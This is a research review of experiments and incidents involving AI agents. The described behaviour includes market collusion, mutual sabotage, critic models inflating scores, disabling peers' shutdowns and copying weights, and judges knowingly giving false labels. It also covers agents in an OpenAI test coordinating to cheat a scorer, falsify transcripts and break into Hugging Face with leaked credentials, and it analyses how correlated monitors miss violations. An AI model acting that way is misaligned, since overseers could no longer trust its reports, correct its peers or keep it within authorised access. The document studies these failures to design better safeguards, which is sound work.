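The Cournot firms colluded without being told to, and agents in other experiments have colluded just as readily. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a simpler market in which three to eight sellers, all with the same wholesale cost, set prices for the same product, each with the goal of making its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

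Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the sellers, but they still matched one another's prices to the penny using only the public price list. Cutting off messages therefore did not have the effect that the theory of larger groups had suggested it might. However, Anthropic doesn't report how high the prices were in each case or how often each group size colluded.

Sellers running on similar models could also match prices without colluding, because they reason alike. Anthropic found that copies of a model often make the same choice in the same situation. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. To distinguish this from collusion, researchers would have to see how the other sellers respond when one cuts its price. If they cut theirs too and then return to the high price, they are keeping up an arrangement.

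Agents that can talk to each other can collude even when the prompt doesn't suggest it. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers who could send private messages over eight rounds. The prompts explained how to send messages and that doing so was optional, but did not hint at coordinating.

The price experiments show that current models quickly recognise a profitable arrangement and need little or no communication to keep it going, so a designer can't assume that agents will fail to find one. The sellers harmed imaginary customers, but they had no rule to break, so none of this shows agents defeating a safety check.

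### Agents that fought instead

Agents with conflicting instructions sabotaged each other in a codebase experiment that Anderson describes. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model the same software to convert, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The sabotage began once they assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and in many runs one agent locked the others out.

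Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model, with four hours per run. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended with one agent winning by force or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the rest and then relented. Agents that made a truce often apologised, removed the harmful code they had planted, and asked a person to step in.

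The truces show how quickly agents with conflicting jobs can start to cooperate. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle the dispute with a contest between their versions of the software. The two losers then gave up on their users' instructions and left the codebase to the third agent.

To end the sabotage, the agents had to work out what the others wanted, propose terms and keep to them. This was not collusion against a check, and it was plainly better than continuing the sabotage, but two agents would need the same abilities to agree on evading a rule. The newer models are better at these things, so a safety agent that relies on conflict between agents may get less protection from it as models improve.

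### An offer of an unfair advantage

In the market experiments, the agents discovered collusion on their own. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents a way to collude and recorded whether they accepted. Each agent played in a four-player game and was offered a private channel to another player of its choice, or a secret strategic hint to share with that player. The researchers told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and did not penalize them for refusing it.

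Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every offer. But these two also accepted the tools when the researchers described them in neutral terms, still as private and exclusive but no longer as unfair. Claude then accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, and Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time.

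When Zeng and Rudzicz offered the same two models harmless tools in similarly neutral words, the models accepted them no more than 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to anything that sounded neutral. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also changed their answers with the wording, and some later denied having accepted a tool when they could see only their public report. An agent that refuses to do something described as "unfair" may be responding to the word as much as to the conduct, and a real opportunity to collude usually won't be described that way.

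When the offer instead raised ethical concerns about using the tool, acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0% and 16%, but three of the four smallest models still accepted more than half the time. Those few sentences nearly stopped the larger models from accepting a collusive tool, although a longer list of prohibitions hardly affected the firms in the Cournot market.

The likely reason is the kind of decision each agent faced. The players had a single offer, with the objection attached, and could turn it down. The firms had to notice that a series of ordinary production decisions had turned into market division, and then give up profit in every round to reverse it. A rule is easier to follow when the agent can tell at once that it applies. A separate reader with access to the whole record would help more with rules that depend on a pattern.

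An agent that accepted a tool also needed its chosen partner to agree before they could form an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the private channel, but only 30% of the offers led to a working channel because it often picked Claude, which refused. The figure for the hint was 3%. One agent that reliably refuses can block much of the collusion if the others happen to approach it. In a larger group, they could approach another agent instead, and agents can find partners in open discussion without monitors noticing.

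Zeng and Rudzicz also let agents keep playing with the tools, using only four small open models. One of the games, Liar's Bar, includes a check on players' honesty. Players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card, and only the next player can challenge the claim. Without the tools, the players challenged 97.6% of the time. Once two of them had a private channel, the pair's challenge rate fell to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points a game. Nearly three-quarters of the pair's messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

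This is the clearest case in these experiments of agents agreeing to disable a check. The player who could expose a bluff agreed not to in exchange for the same promise, though a dedicated safety agent would rarely need such a promise.

### What "bypassing guardrails" meant in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, May 2026) describes five towns simulated by the company Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents and ran for 15 days, and the towns differed only in the models behind the agents. Agents had to earn energy to survive. They could talk, vote and pass laws, and they could also punch, steal and set fire to buildings.

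The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. They appeared in the agents' prompts as a town constitution, notes in the instructions, and warnings attached to the tools. Agents could file complaints at the town's police station, but no crime was ever punished.

The outcomes varied widely. Emergence AI's own account, *Emergence World*, reports that the agents on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes, and that those on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 in about four days, by which point they had all died. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only 2, but they failed to look after themselves and died within a week. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents committed none, and all ten survived. For a fifth town with a mixture of models, the company reports 352 crimes and the paper reports 237.

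Emergence AI concluded that agents were in some cases "finding ways to circumvent or violate intended guardrails". For the crimes, this means that an agent used a tool the platform had given it, after reading that it shouldn't, and nothing blocked it from doing so. The platform did enforce some other rules in software. For example, Akkil and colleagues explain that it blocked any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent said. The crime counts don't measure how well agents can defeat a check like that.

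They also don't measure collusion, since one agent can punch another without help. Better evidence comes from Akkil and colleagues' search for corrupt deals. In the Grok town alone, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. But when the researchers checked the offers from all five towns against the records of votes and payments, they could confirm only two vote trades, one of which the recipient publicly rejected and refunded. No bribe went through, because the money never arrived, the vote went the other way, or somebody returned the payment.

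These agents were willing to make corrupt offers but had no way to hold one another to them. Economists would expect this of bargains that no court will enforce. A study that counted offers, or let a language model count them, would therefore greatly exaggerate how much collusion took place. The model that searched the mixed town's logs for deception raised 28 flags, of which the researchers could confirm 12.

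The company also reported that peaceful Claude agents had picked up coercive habits from their neighbours in the mixed town. The paper attributes three crimes to the two Claude agents there, out of 8,168 actions. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions among other Groks to 0.4% in the mixed town. Both comparisons rely on one published run per town, so they are more useful as reasons to run further experiments than as measurements.

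Emergence AI, which Verdict describes as an agentic AI startup, argues that companies need formally verified safety systems. It sells agent systems to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in what customers believe about agent safety. In September, Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reported for the news site Semafor on eight further simulations by the company, this time about cybersecurity threats. According to the article, agents can easily team up to get around safety restrictions. How much this matters for safety agents depends on what the restrictions were, which the word "bypass" leaves unclear. If they were sentences in a prompt, as in May, the agents had no enforcer to defeat. If software or another model enforced them, the result would be far more serious.

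### Adding enforcement to the same town

Another company has since tested the effect of enforcing the rules in such a town. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town from Emergence AI's published prompts and logs, using only Grok agents because the Grok town had been the most violent. Over four studies and 79 runs, they compared sanctions for proven crimes with software that blocked crimes before they happened.

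In 18 runs, the software refused all 341 crimes that the agents attempted. That many attempts show that the agents hadn't become peaceful. If the software had missed even a few per cent of them, there would have been crimes in the town.

Sanctions did much less. In the third study, one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run with sanctions and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It typically committed its next crime about one hour of game time after a sanction. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them, which makes reporting less attractive. A company that rewards agents for reporting would have to allow for this.

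The fines that changed the firms' behaviour in the Cournot market came straight out of the profit that each firm's prompt told it to maximise. Sanctions failed in the town, where the worst offender's instructions pushed it towards crime, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge, and a sanction didn't change those instructions. Punishment probably works on a language model only to the extent that it affects the goal the model has been given, whereas a block doesn't depend on that goal.

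The three researchers work for CoordX and helped design the system they tested, though they registered their plans in advance and published all the runs. The agents had no means of attacking the software, so the perfect record shows how well a sound block works, but not how hard it is to build.

### When written rules hold without enforcement

Written rules can change how a group of agents behaves even if nobody enforces them. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed agents in a simulated grid world where survival was hard, and scored each society from 0 to 1 on productivity, survival and lack of conflict. With a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the agents scored 0.249. With a constitution that Claude Opus 4.5 had written with the scoring in mind, they scored 0.332.

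The researchers then used a language model to produce variations on constitutions over many generations and kept the ones that scored best. The final version scored 0.556 and eliminated conflict between the agents without fines, blocks or a safety agent.

The deterrence condition suggests why agents followed this constitution but not the ban on market division. Fighting over resources leaves most agents worse off, so an agent has little to gain by breaking a rule against it when the others comply. If that gain, Δπ, is zero or negative, the condition holds without any sanction. In the worked example, the firms in the Cournot market gave up $356 a round by obeying their rules, and the benefit went to customers outside the game.

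The two studies also differ in that one used a constitution chosen through a long search for wording that worked on those agents in that world, while the other used a single fixed text. A similar search might find a better ban on market division. Until someone tries this in the same market, it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the incentives and how much from the wording.

Training matters too. The Claude agents in Emergence World went 15 days without stealing anything or punching anyone, although stealing could have helped them survive. The rules prohibited both theft and deception, but the agents were less careful about deception. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases, more than in any other town, in which a Claude agent begged for credits by claiming to have none when its account showed that it had some.

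Most rules that a company would give to a safety agent are closer to the market ban. For example, "Delete no production data without approval" protects customers, but following it can slow the task agent's repair or make its job fail. If a rule helps every agent, a company can reasonably put it in the prompt and expect agents to follow it fairly well, but a rule that gets in the task agent's way needs an enforcer.

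### What these tests can't show

All of these settings are artificial, and most reward winning. The Cournot firms' prompts asked for maximum profit and advised them to settle on an allocation only once they were confident that nothing would earn more, which is close to asking for the strategy that the study counts as collusion. In Zeng and Rudzicz's experiment, such instructions explained at most part of the behaviour. When they removed the instructions to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel every time, and the eight open models didn't change at all.

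Coding agents at work also have a goal that their users care about, but they usually have other instructions, a person to ask, and no rival to beat. Rates from a card game or a two-firm market therefore can't be used as estimates of how often such agents would collude. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and results for one generation can quickly go out of date, as the change from sabotage to truces between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 shows.

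Models may also realise that they are in a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. Agents in simulations notice too. In Emergence World, an agent called Mira began testing whether its posts on the town billboard could influence the people watching.

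Models' suspicion that a scenario isn't real could bias the results in either direction. A model that suspects a test may refuse to collude because it expects the examiners to disapprove, so the experiments would understate the problem. They would overstate it if a model colludes because it thinks it is playing a game, where bluffing and ganging up are normal and nobody gets hurt. A low rate of collusion in a test is therefore weak evidence that agents would refuse in real work, particularly for models that nearly always suspect a test.

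More importantly, none of these experiments combined a written constitution, a separate model to enforce it, and task agents with their own reason to work together to get past that model. ORBIT had safety agents, but its researchers told the task agents to collude. In the market and town experiments, agents had their own reasons to break rules, but any enforcer was ordinary code.

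## Does a checking model go easy on another model?

A safety agent may be too lenient with a task agent even without a bribe or a shared reward. It might protect another AI model, overrate work that resembles its own, or overlook the same things the task agent did. Most of the evidence comes from models grading other models' work, which is similar but not identical to a safety agent's job.

### Grading a peer that faces shutdown

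The best-known study is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, by Potter and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. They gave a model, the "critic agent", a routine job at a fictional AI company. If the critic did the job faithfully, the company would shut down another model.

In one job, the critic scored 20 of the other model's outputs against a benchmark. The researchers made the outputs bad enough that an honest score would fall below the shutdown threshold. In another job, the critic had to grade a year of steady financial losses on a scale from A to C. The guidelines called for a C, which would trigger the shutdown. Other jobs gave the critic access to the shutdown settings, or to the files that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

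The researchers never prompted the critic to protect its peer. They only gave it information about the two models' past work together, in a company file or a stored memory, and in some versions also in its instructions. They varied this history, so the trust rating in the record was 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In one job, they also varied whether the critic believed people were monitoring it.

All eight models in the study protected peers in some way. They protected cooperative peers more, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. The table gives details for four of the models, taken from Kahn (2026), *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, and Dietrich (2026), *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*.

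| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97% of trials, disabled a peer's shutdown in up to 95%, and inflated scores |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Disabled a trusted peer's shutdown in 99.7% of trials |
| GPT-5.2 | Inflated scores and disabled shutdowns at moderate rates, but copied no weights |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Openly refused the job and called the shutdown unethical |

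The figures near 100% are for disabling shutdowns and copying weights, so they don't show how often a critic grades dishonestly. But the critics' private notes show that some of the inflated scores were deliberate. Gemini 3 Pro made up technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift its peer above the threshold. Some critics also inflated scores only when they thought nobody was watching. A safety agent that treated a task agent's violations this way would be colluding with it, even if the task agent didn't know.

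Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals obstruct the job, but the people in charge know that something has gone wrong and can take over. They wouldn't know to do so with an inflated score, because they would believe that the check had worked.

### How well the result holds up

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five of the eight models and 50 runs per condition. The replication confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter's team also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had updated the model. The 99.7% is therefore best read as a result for one version of one model in one scenario.

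The replication also tested whether the critics were loyal to AI models in particular. In some runs, the critic instead graded a human employee who had the same history of working with it and would be fired for a low score. Across four models, the critics protected the human about as much as the AI. This counts against the idea that AI models favor other AI models, and suggests that the critics are more broadly reluctant to harm whoever they are judging.

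Potter's team had left several explanations open. The models might have been playing a role, repeating patterns from human writing, or applying an idea of harm from their safety training too widely, or they might really have been motivated to preserve their peers. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "something resembling AI solidarity". Peter Wallich calls that idea too anthropomorphic in *AI Models Lie, Cheat, and Steal to Protect Other Models* (2026), and the result with human employees supports him. Berkeley RDI, the group behind the study, uses "peer-preservation" in its newsletter *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) only to describe the behaviour, without claiming that the models have genuine intent.

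Among five sizes of Qwen3.5 tested in the replication, the smaller ones generally protected peers more. This is another drawback of using a small, cheap model as the safety agent, besides its trouble with long constitutions.

Critics often attribute results like these to the prompts. In March 2026, Google DeepMind reported that earlier findings of models scheming to save themselves came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley research, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. The team also repeated one scenario in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, tools that companies use to run agents, and Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied a peer's weights there too.

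Another objection to the scenarios is that a bad score ended the peer's existence. *Who Is Your Evaluator Protecting?* (2026) infers from the study's design that the effect has three conditions: the checker knows it is judging another model, its verdict decides whether that model continues, and the checker can tell from what it reads that the verdict decides this. A safety agent that blocks the deletion of a bookings table usually meets only the first condition, because the task agent loses one action and carries on. If the company retired any agent with too many blocked actions, and the safety agent knew this, the case would be much more like the Berkeley experiment.

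Other experiments show that models don't always protect their peers. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models on shutdown decisions and found three patterns, including full compliance. *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate model that refused to do a task. Anthropic's models never threatened the subordinate, but every model from another developer did. A checker's role may affect how it treats another model as much as the fact that both are AI.

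### Changing a verdict because of what it will do

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found dishonest verdicts even when no model faced shutdown. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved mass surveillance, and others involved experiments meant to distress AI systems. A judge model then had to label whether Claude had followed its instructions. Because Claude had refused in every transcript, the correct label was always "non-compliant".

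The researchers changed only what they told the judge about how the labels would be used. In the standard version, they said transcripts labeled "non-compliant" would become negative training examples, so an honest label would teach future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, they said transcripts labeled "compliant" would become the negative examples. In a third version, they did not mention any use.

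In the standard version, the five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls, compared with 1% to 14% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. When the researchers reversed the consequence, the rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 85.6% to 16.7% for Claude Mythos Preview. With no stated use, Mythos Preview's rate was 27.8%.

The judges' reasoning often shows that they knew the right answer. In one case, Mythos Preview noted that the literal answer was "non-compliant", considered what the label would teach future models, and answered "compliant". It could have declined to answer. When the researchers added an explicit option to decline, most Claude judges usually took it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls.

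A stricter definition of compliance reduced wrong labels to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the Claude judges, but many of them then failed to give valid labels. Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused. For a safety agent, giving no valid label is much better than giving a wrong one, as long as the software treats a missing verdict as a block.

This is strong evidence that a checker can recognise the correct verdict and knowingly give another, but weak evidence of loyalty, because the researchers never changed whose behaviour the judge was assessing. A Claude judge might have defended the same refusal by another company's model. The gap between developers is also hard to interpret, since the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

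The result also doesn't transfer directly to the booking example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused to take part in something harmful, whereas a task agent that deletes live bookings causes the harm itself. A safety agent probably has no moral objection to a rule that protects customers' data. But if a company's constitution contained a rule that the safety agent considered wrong, the company couldn't count on the agent to enforce it honestly.

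### Preferring work that resembles one's own

A checker can also be lenient unintentionally because of self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own answers more highly than they deserve. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes how researchers try to separate this bias from accurate judgment, for example by using tasks with verifiable answers.

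*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares how models rank their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges rank the same answers. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models were mostly responding to something in the answers themselves.

One possible cause is familiarity. Earlier research found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. For the same reason, a judge could favour text from closely related models, as when one Claude model checks another.

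The evidence on whether models favour others from the same family is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that work with images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, and nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed a preference within the family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised the win rate of a smaller Gemma model by 3.8% compared with other judges, and a Llama judge did much the same for a smaller Llama model, but a Qwen judge lowered a Qwen model's win rate by 2.8%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant preference for any of three model families.

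Style probably matters more for medical advice or feedback on a story than for a tool call, because a command to delete a table looks much the same whichever model writes it. But the explanation that comes with the command can carry a model's style, so a safety agent that reads the task agent's explanation may be more prone to this bias than one that sees only the command.

Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. *Section 4b*, a summary of that part of the card, reports a difference of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

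A low score on this test suggests that the newer models don't favour the name "Claude". It doesn't rule out self-preference, since the medical judges favoured their own answers even when nobody told them who wrote each answer.

### Reviewing an action in the same conversation

A stronger bias appears when a model reviews an action it has just taken. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The researchers presented the same action either in a new conversation, as something a user wanted reviewed, or as part of the model's own earlier output. Any difference in the rating therefore came from the presentation.

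In a coding test, a fresh review rated a randomly chosen working solution above a randomly chosen faulty one about 99% of the time. When the model wrote and rated the code in the same response, the figure fell to about 89%. The ratings of faulty code rose the most.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh review, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code that they had written under the influence of hostile text. Letting a model reason more did not consistently help.

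Telling the checker who wrote the code had little effect. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the same model, another model or nobody. In the coding tests, the bias also shrank or vanished when a different model had actually written the code. The bias apparently came from the checker's own earlier commitment, not from a belief that it should protect a fellow model.

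A separate safety agent should mostly avoid this bias, because it receives each proposed action as something to review and hasn't already committed to it. Even two copies of one model avoid most of the bias if they work in separate conversations. The bias may also help explain why a task agent gained so little from checking its own work in the earlier experiment on missing safety steps.

When a checker shares the task agent's conversation, testing it on a fixed set of another model's code can overstate its accuracy. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 separated good code from bad in 99% of comparisons on such a set, even in the format that produced the bias, but in only 89% when it rated its own code.

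Khullar and colleagues call these failures "collusion-like" because the checker approves bad actions by its own model. But they found the failures in models that were very unlikely to be scheming, so even many such misses in a log are poor evidence of collusion.

### When two models miss the same thing

A checker is lenient if it misses a violation by one agent but would have caught the same violation by an unrelated agent. If it would miss the violation whichever agent committed it, it has a blind spot.

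Similar models are likely to share such blind spots. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues argue that this similarity weakens the oversight of AI by AI. They had judge models assess dozens of open models, on thousands of questions each. *Who Judges Matters* adds that judges favour models that behave like them. A checker that resembles the model it checks may therefore miss some errors and judge others too generously. Anthropic's finding that copies of a model often make the same choice supports this concern.

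The cost of shared errors is easiest to see with two checkers. Suppose that a company has two safety agents review every action, and that each misses 10% of violations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same violation in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If their misses are correlated, the joint rate is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the two always miss the same violations. With p = 0.10 and ρ = 0.5, the joint rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

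| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but it shows how much less a second checker can help when both tend to miss the same violations. Out of 1,000 violations, 55 would get past both checkers, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. Each checker would still score the same when tested alone.

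Adding more copies might hardly help, as with the eight critics that share a cause of silence. If the correlation comes entirely from violations that every copy misses, those make up about 5.3% of all violations, and the joint miss rate can't fall below that.

To measure the correlation, a company would give both checkers the same known violations and count how many both missed. Even unrelated models would show some correlation, because some violations are hard for any checker to spot. Comparing related and unrelated pairs on the same violations would show how much the relationship adds to the correlation.

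The same problem affects a single safety agent that checks a closely related task agent. The safety agent might miss 10% of violations in a test with a wide range of models, but a much larger share when it checks this task agent in use. To measure that share, the test would need to include violations that this task agent had committed.

### An experiment to tell loyalty, bias and shared error apart

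A researcher could separate these causes by showing a safety agent the same violation many times and changing one thing at a time. In the booking example, the violation would be a command to delete the live table, with a short explanation of why the repair requires it. A copy of the safety agent's model, a related model, an unrelated model and a person would each write the explanation. Independent reviewers would check that all four versions were equally unconvincing.

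The researcher would also vary whom the prompt named as the author, regardless of who had really written the explanation, and whether a block would lead to the author's shutdown. Finally, in a separate conversation, the researcher would ask the safety agent whether the command deletes live data. The three causes predict different results:

| Test | Loyalty | Preference for familiar work | Shared blind spot |
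|---|---|---|---|
| Change the named author | Verdict changes | Little change | No change |
| Add the threat of shutdown | More violations allowed | No change | No change |
| Change the real author | Little change if the named author stays the same | Verdict changes | No change |
| Ask directly about the violation | Safety agent recognises it | Safety agent usually recognises it | Safety agent doesn't recognise it |

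If the threat of shutdown made the safety agent just as lenient towards a person, the cause would be a general reluctance to do harm rather than loyalty to other models. The researcher could test whether the agent disagrees with the rule itself by changing what the verdict would be used for, as Lynch and colleagues did.

The researcher would need about 200 verdicts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Four real authors, two named authors and two possible consequences make 16 conditions, or 3,200 verdicts. A model's decision cost an average of $0.22 in Jing's tests, and at that price the verdicts would cost about $700.

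## Have agents outside designed experiments worked together against a check?

Researchers designed nearly every situation described so far, often with a rival to beat or a prize to share. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI worked together on a far larger scale during a test of something else. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Much of their effort went into fooling a model they expected to check their work, though OpenAI had never set one up.

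Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Two work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report, published the same day.

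### An impossible task and an imagined checker

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag, and its instructions require it to use the specified flaw to do so. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents from July 7 onwards. Of those that attacked Hugging Face, about 95% ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

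The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake, because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the flag. In its technical report, OpenAI counts 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any of its models. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

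The main board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help. It had noticed that agents could leave messages for each other in an internal service they all used to install software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without doing it. Submitting these flags would have given them a perfect score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained them. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and took it to mean that a model would read each transcript to check this. They spent days trying to get past this imagined reader. That probably explains why, as Ajeya Cotra says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents kept coordinating even after they had found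 the answers.

Agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating called themselves "poisoned". They expected the reader of their transcript to find the evidence and fail them, whatever they did next.

### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task as its founder took over the founder's notes. Each agent had a limited budget of work, and this one had far more left. It began to hand out assignments aimed at finding a way to make impossible tasks possible, falsify or erase the record of what agents had done, or interfere with the scoring. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

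The agents also developed rules for sharing the work. An agent could own a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Sometimes this went smoothly, as when one agent went silent and another announced a countdown before taking over its job, and no veto arrived. Another time, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, then went ahead. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, though at least one acted on a signed message apparently without checking the signature.

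The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project and was aimed at finding records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They ran commands inside the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, many of the agents abruptly stopped, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

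Despite this effort, the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by July 13. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, but the ones the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests. Wijk and colleagues point out that a more skilful falsification would be harder to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. But the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators did contain the falsified entries, so a model checking these agents might have seen false entries or true ones, depending on which record it received.

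### Why agents joined, and what some of them risked

The investigators used a model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and an agent could have several motives. The model labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had an assignment or a share of the work, and 21 mentioned helping the others. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

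These agents hardly needed to bargain. Nearly all of them ran on the same model and many had the same problem, so any general way to fool the scorer would help them all. They shared most discoveries freely, even when sharing didn't help with their own task, and rarely made explicit trades. In theory, each agent could have waited for the others to do the work, but the investigators didn't notice any doing so.

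Some agents took part in experiments that could end their run and any chance of passing. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer got permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to trigger a restart of its system and never reported back. Other agents then warned against repeating the test.

Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, so they were not necessarily acting out of devotion to the group. One poisoned agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then gave in to pressure from the others because "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Minutes before submitting, an agent with better prospects deleted an experiment it had set up, because it estimated that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of helping it and perhaps more than a 20% risk of spoiling its submission. Several agents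 did show real generosity by setting up experiments whose results would arrive only after their own runs had ended.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was outside their task. One justified carrying on, on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Another stopped because nobody had authorised it to harm a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorisation. Claude Code's checker has made similar mistakes about consent. In a group like this one, a safety agent would also have to recognise that a task agent can't consent on a person's behalf.

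Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and left. Within the group that was breaking into other people's systems, one agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. OpenAI says that a few agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

But none of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. The agents also had no obvious channel for reporting and no reward for doing it.

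### Which checks were running

OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Other safeguards didn't cover these tests. The table separates the checks the agents faced from those they only imagined.

| Check | Was it running? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use only the specified flaw | Yes, in the task | Many agents understood it and looked for ways round it |
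| Isolation from other agents and the internet | Yes | The agents broke it |
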